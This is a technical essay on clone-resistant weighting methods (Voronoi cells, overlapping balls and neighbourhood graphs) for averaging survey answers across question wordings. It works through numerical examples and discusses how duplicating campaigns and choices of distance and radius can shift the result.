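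### Voronoi cells

Procaccia and colleagues use weights of roughly that kind in their method for training chatbots. An item's Voronoi cell is the part of the space of all possible items that lies closer to it than to any other item on the list, and its weight is the fraction of the space that this cell covers. In their example, the space is a square with sides of length 1, and the list has three items, each at a different corner. They then add a fourth item close to one of the three.

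| Position | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the near-copy | – | 0.395 |

The original and its near-copy have a combined weight of 0.42, not much more than the original had alone, and the other two weights barely change. But the near-copy has almost sixteen times the weight of the original, because it is on the side facing the rest of the square, which leaves the original only a sliver along the edge. As the copy moves closer, the original's weight shrinks towards zero. If the copy coincides with the original, they split the cell equally and each has a weight of 0.1875. Berriaud and Wattenhofer object to this jump and to the unfairness between neighbours.

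Neither defect matters much to a frame average if neighbouring frames get the same answers, because the pair's total weight changes smoothly. The defects could matter a great deal for a pair like "forbid" and "not allow", which a measure of wording might treat as similar even though they can get different answers.

A more serious difficulty for frames is that someone has to decide where the space of possible frames ends. Suppose "welfare" is at 0 on a line, "assistance to the poor" is at 3, a near-copy of it is at 3.2, and the space runs from −1 to 4. "Welfare" gets everything up to the midpoint at 1.5, which is half the space, so the average is 43.25% with or without the copy. If the space runs from −1 to 9 instead, "welfare" gets a quarter of it and the average rises to 53.6%, even though the frames and answers are the same.

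Procaccia and colleagues tested their method on descriptions of Paris. An AI model wrote the descriptions and played judges who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. After the researchers added approximate clones to the data, the standard training method scored art highest instead of romance. With Voronoi weights, the scores for the three topics hardly changed. The researchers chose the topics and judges to show the problem, and they draw no conclusion about how common clones are in real training data.

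### Overlapping balls

Berriaud and Wattenhofer draw a ball of radius r around each frame and count only the space inside the balls, which avoids having to draw a boundary around the whole space. Each point inside the balls counts as one vote, divided equally among all the frames within distance r of it. A frame's weight is its share of the votes. They prove that, with ordinary straight-line distance and α = 2r, these weights meet all five requirements.

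On the line, with r = 1, the ball around "welfare" runs from −1 to 1. The balls around the two phrases about the poor run from 2 to 4 and from 2.2 to 4.2. Together the three cover a length of 4.2. "Welfare" has 2 of this to itself. Each phrase about the poor has 0.2 to itself and half of the 1.8 that they share, or 1.1 in all. The weights are therefore 2/4.2, 1.1/4.2 and 1.1/4.2, which are 0.476, 0.262 and 0.262, and the frame average is

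0.476 × 22.5 + 0.524 × 64 = 44.2%.

The average was 43.25% without the near-copy, and adding the copy under equal weights raises it to 50.2%. When similar frames share their influence, listing the phrase at 3.2 a hundred more times changes nothing further, because the repeats cover nothing that the first listing didn't.

The discount also fades with distance. A phrase at distance 4.5 instead of 3.2 would overlap less with "assistance to the poor", and the pair would have a combined weight of 0.64. At 5 or beyond, it would count as a separate frame, and the pair would have a combined weight of two thirds. This fading reduces the risk of the asymmetry bias, which penalises members of large groups, but doesn't remove it, because a phrase that raises a partly new consideration still gets less than a full share.

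Berriaud and colleagues divide each weight into a private part and parts shared with particular neighbours, so that people can see why an item has been discounted. "Assistance to the poor" has a weight of 0.262, of which 0.048 is private and 0.214 is shared with the near-copy. A survey agency could publish such a breakdown.

Because the method gives up class continuity, exact duplicates can still have a limited effect when frames are moderately close. Suppose "welfare" is at 0 and "assistance to the poor" is at 1.5, again with r = 1, so that the balls overlap. Each frame has a weight of one half. Adding an exact duplicate of "assistance to the poor" lowers the weight of "welfare" to 0.476, because the duplicate gets a share of the overlap. More duplicates can lower it to 0.429 at most, so they can raise the average from 43.25% to at most 46.2%.

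The average also depends on the number of dimensions. If the three frames from the first example are placed in a plane, with the same distances between them, the average rises from 44.2% to 44.5%. In 1,000 dimensions, the balls around the two phrases about the poor hardly overlap, and the average is 50.2%, the same as under equal weights. Computer representations of text often have that many dimensions, so a surveyor who took the frames' positions from one and kept r = 1 would barely reduce the near-copy's effect on the average.

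### Neighbourhood graphs

Berriaud and colleagues solve this problem by using only the distances between listed frames, without any surrounding space. An obvious way to do so, grouping all frames within a fixed distance of each other and giving the groups equal weights, makes the weights jump when a distance crosses the cut-off. If the cut-off is 1, moving two phrases from 0.99 apart to 1.01 apart splits one group into two and lowers the weight of "welfare" from one half to one third.

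Berriaud and colleagues compute each frame's weight at every radius r from 0 to α, then average the results. At each radius, they link two frames if they are at most r apart. Two frames belong to the same class if they are linked to each other and to exactly the same other frames. In the simplest version, which they call class-uniform, every class gets the same total weight and divides it equally among its members.

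In the survey example, let r be uniform between 0 and 2. Below 0.2, no frames are linked, so each has a weight of one third. From 0.2 to 2, the two phrases about the poor form a class, and "welfare" has one half. A tenth of the radii fall in the lower range, so the weight on "welfare" is

0.1 × 1/3 + 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.483.

Each phrase about the poor has 0.258, and the frame average is 43.9%. It would be the same in any number of dimensions.

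Oddly, deleting one frame can still lower the weight of another. Berriaud and colleagues prove that this happens in some cases under every graph rule with the symmetry and locality they require. An agency that withdrew one wording could therefore reduce the influence of another that it kept.

### What a duplicating campaign can gain

Equal weights set no limit on what copies can gain, but Berriaud and colleagues prove one for their graph weights. Let n be the number of frames before the campaign, and suppose that every copy lies within a distance ρ of the target frame. For the class-uniform rule with uniform radii from 0 to α, the target and its copies together can have at most

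(the original weight of all frames within α of the target) + 2n²ρ/α.

A tighter cluster of copies therefore gains less, and the limit is the same for ten copies as for ten million.

The formula is too loose to be useful in the survey example. With n = 2, ρ = 0.2 and α = 2, it gives a limit of 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, but weights never exceed 1 anyway. With 20 frames, ρ would have to be below α/8,000 to keep the second term under 0.1. A direct calculation gives a tighter limit. If all the copies lie between 3 and 3.2, they form a single class at every radius from 0.2 up, so "welfare" keeps a weight of at least 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45. The campaign can therefore raise the average to 45.3% at most.

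Simulations also suggest that the weights do better than the formula guarantees. Berriaud and colleagues created an artificial feed of 26 posts and added a campaign of 20 close variants of one of them. The campaign had nearly half of the feed with equal weights, but only about as much as a few independent posts with graph weights. In random feeds of 30 posts, the campaign's share levelled off as more variants were added, at a value roughly proportional to ρ/α.

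### Choosing the distance and the radius

So far, no survey researchers appear to have used these methods. Physicists and forecasters use inverse-covariance weights on real data, while Delemazure and colleagues tried them on simulated scores. Procaccia and colleagues used AI-written text and AI judges. Berriaud and Wattenhofer developed ball weights for AI benchmarks and mention questionnaires that match voters to parties as another possible use. The graph weights have been tested on synthetic feeds. The positions 0, 3 and 3.2 in the survey example are invented, and a surveyor would have to replace them with measured distances.

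Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the choice of distance to the user, and this choice can decide the result. In the 1984 survey, the figures were 24.4% for "welfare", 64.1% for "assistance to the poor" and 69.6% for "caring for the poor". One simple distance is the proportion of distinct words that two phrases don't share. The two phrases about the poor share two of their six distinct words, so they are 2/3 apart, and "welfare" is 1 away from both. With radii from 0 to 1, the class-uniform rule gives an average of 50.3%. Another simple distance is the gap between the percentages, which is 5.5 points for the two phrases about the poor and about 40 or more for the other pairs. With radii from 0 to 20 points, the rule gives an average of 47.6%. Spending goes up under the first distance but not the second, and a surveyor could defend either.

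The radius of the balls, α/2, also affects the frame average. Here α is the distance beyond which frames count as unrelated. The table shows the average for different values of α, using the same invented positions.

| α | Overlapping balls | Neighbourhood graphs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50.2% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 45.1% | 44.6% |
| 2 | 44.2% | 43.9% |
| 5 | 45.3% | 46.3% |
| 20 | 48.4% | 49.2% |

If α is tiny, the method treats even the near-copy as a new frame, and if α is huge, it treats "welfare" and the phrases about the poor as near-copies of each other, so both extremes give equal weights. Any α between 1 and 5 keeps the average well below 50%, so a surveyor who is sure of the distances doesn't need to set α very precisely here. The result would be more sensitive to α for a list without such a clear gap between its groups.

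An agency could publish its distance and radius in advance, just as it could publish its list of frames. The same rule would then apply to every frame added later, but anyone who knew the rule could write frames to suit it.

The easiest way to do so is to spread the copies out. With r = 1, a reworded phrase at 5 instead of 3.2 shares no weight with "assistance to the poor", and the average is 50.2%. Adding a second reworded phrase at 7 raises it to 53.6%. Berriaud and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may place copies just beyond α. They reply that messages reinforce each other less as they become less alike, so a defender can choose α to cover the range in which repetition still persuades. That is reasonable for a news feed, but a distant rewording can shift a frame average without reinforcing other messages, as long as it gets the same answers and is far enough away to count as new.

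Measuring distance by people's answers closes this loophole, because a change in wording moves a frame away from the others only if it changes the answers, and then the frame is no longer a copy. But this measure also gives a frame less weight when its answers agree with those of other frames. Suppose five wordings raise five different considerations and 60% of people support more spending under each, while a sixth wording is alarming and gets 5% support. If the distance is the gap between total answers and α is less than 55 points, the five frames share half the weight and the alarming frame gets the other half. The average is then 32.5%, compared with 50.8% under equal weights.

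Measuring distance by wording has the opposite weakness, which someone could exploit by adding a frame that is worded like an existing one but gets different answers. Suppose opponents of spending find a phrase that sits at 3.2 on the wording scale, right beside "assistance to the poor", but gets only 30%. Fairness requires the two frames to share their weight. The ball method then gives an average of 35.3%, lower than the 38.8% under equal weights. In this case, weights designed to stop manipulation make it more effective. A surveyor could guard against this by requiring frames to be close in both wording and answers before they share weight, as the two-part definition of approximate clones does for chatbot answers. One way is to scale the two distances and use the larger, though someone would still have to choose the scales.

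### When repetition is evidence

Sharing weight assumes that a second, similar frame adds little. That is true when someone rewords a phrase to move the average, but several people may also independently choose similar phrases because they find them the natural way to describe the issue. In the artificial feed, six of the original 26 posts were similar but came from independent users, and the graph weights discounted them along with the campaign's copies. Berriaud and colleagues accept that any protection of this kind will discount genuine agreement if the distance measure doesn't separate it from coordination.

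*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) reviews research on dependent sources, which separates the two cases by where the information came from. Experts who use the same data or methods add little to one another, however reliable each is, and agreement between sources that copy each other isn't independent confirmation. Someone who combines their opinions therefore has to judge how dependent the sources are as well as how reliable they are.

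The statistical weights can reflect that judgment through the correlation between errors. If the errors under two phrases about the poor have a correlation of only 0.5, the pair gets a combined weight of 0.57 instead of 0.5, because the second phrase corrects some of the error in the first. Distance-based weights don't include this correlation, so two phrases that are 0.2 apart get the same discount whether one campaign wrote both or two survey organisations arrived at them separately.

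How much this matters depends on what the weights represent. If they are probabilities that a frame reveals the true preference, then two organisations independently choosing similar words is some evidence that the words suit the question, though both may have followed the same convention. If the weights express how much each view of the policy deserves to count, it doesn't matter how many people thought of a phrase. A surveyor who wants independent invention to count has to record who wrote each phrase and what they had read, because the wording and the answers don't show this.
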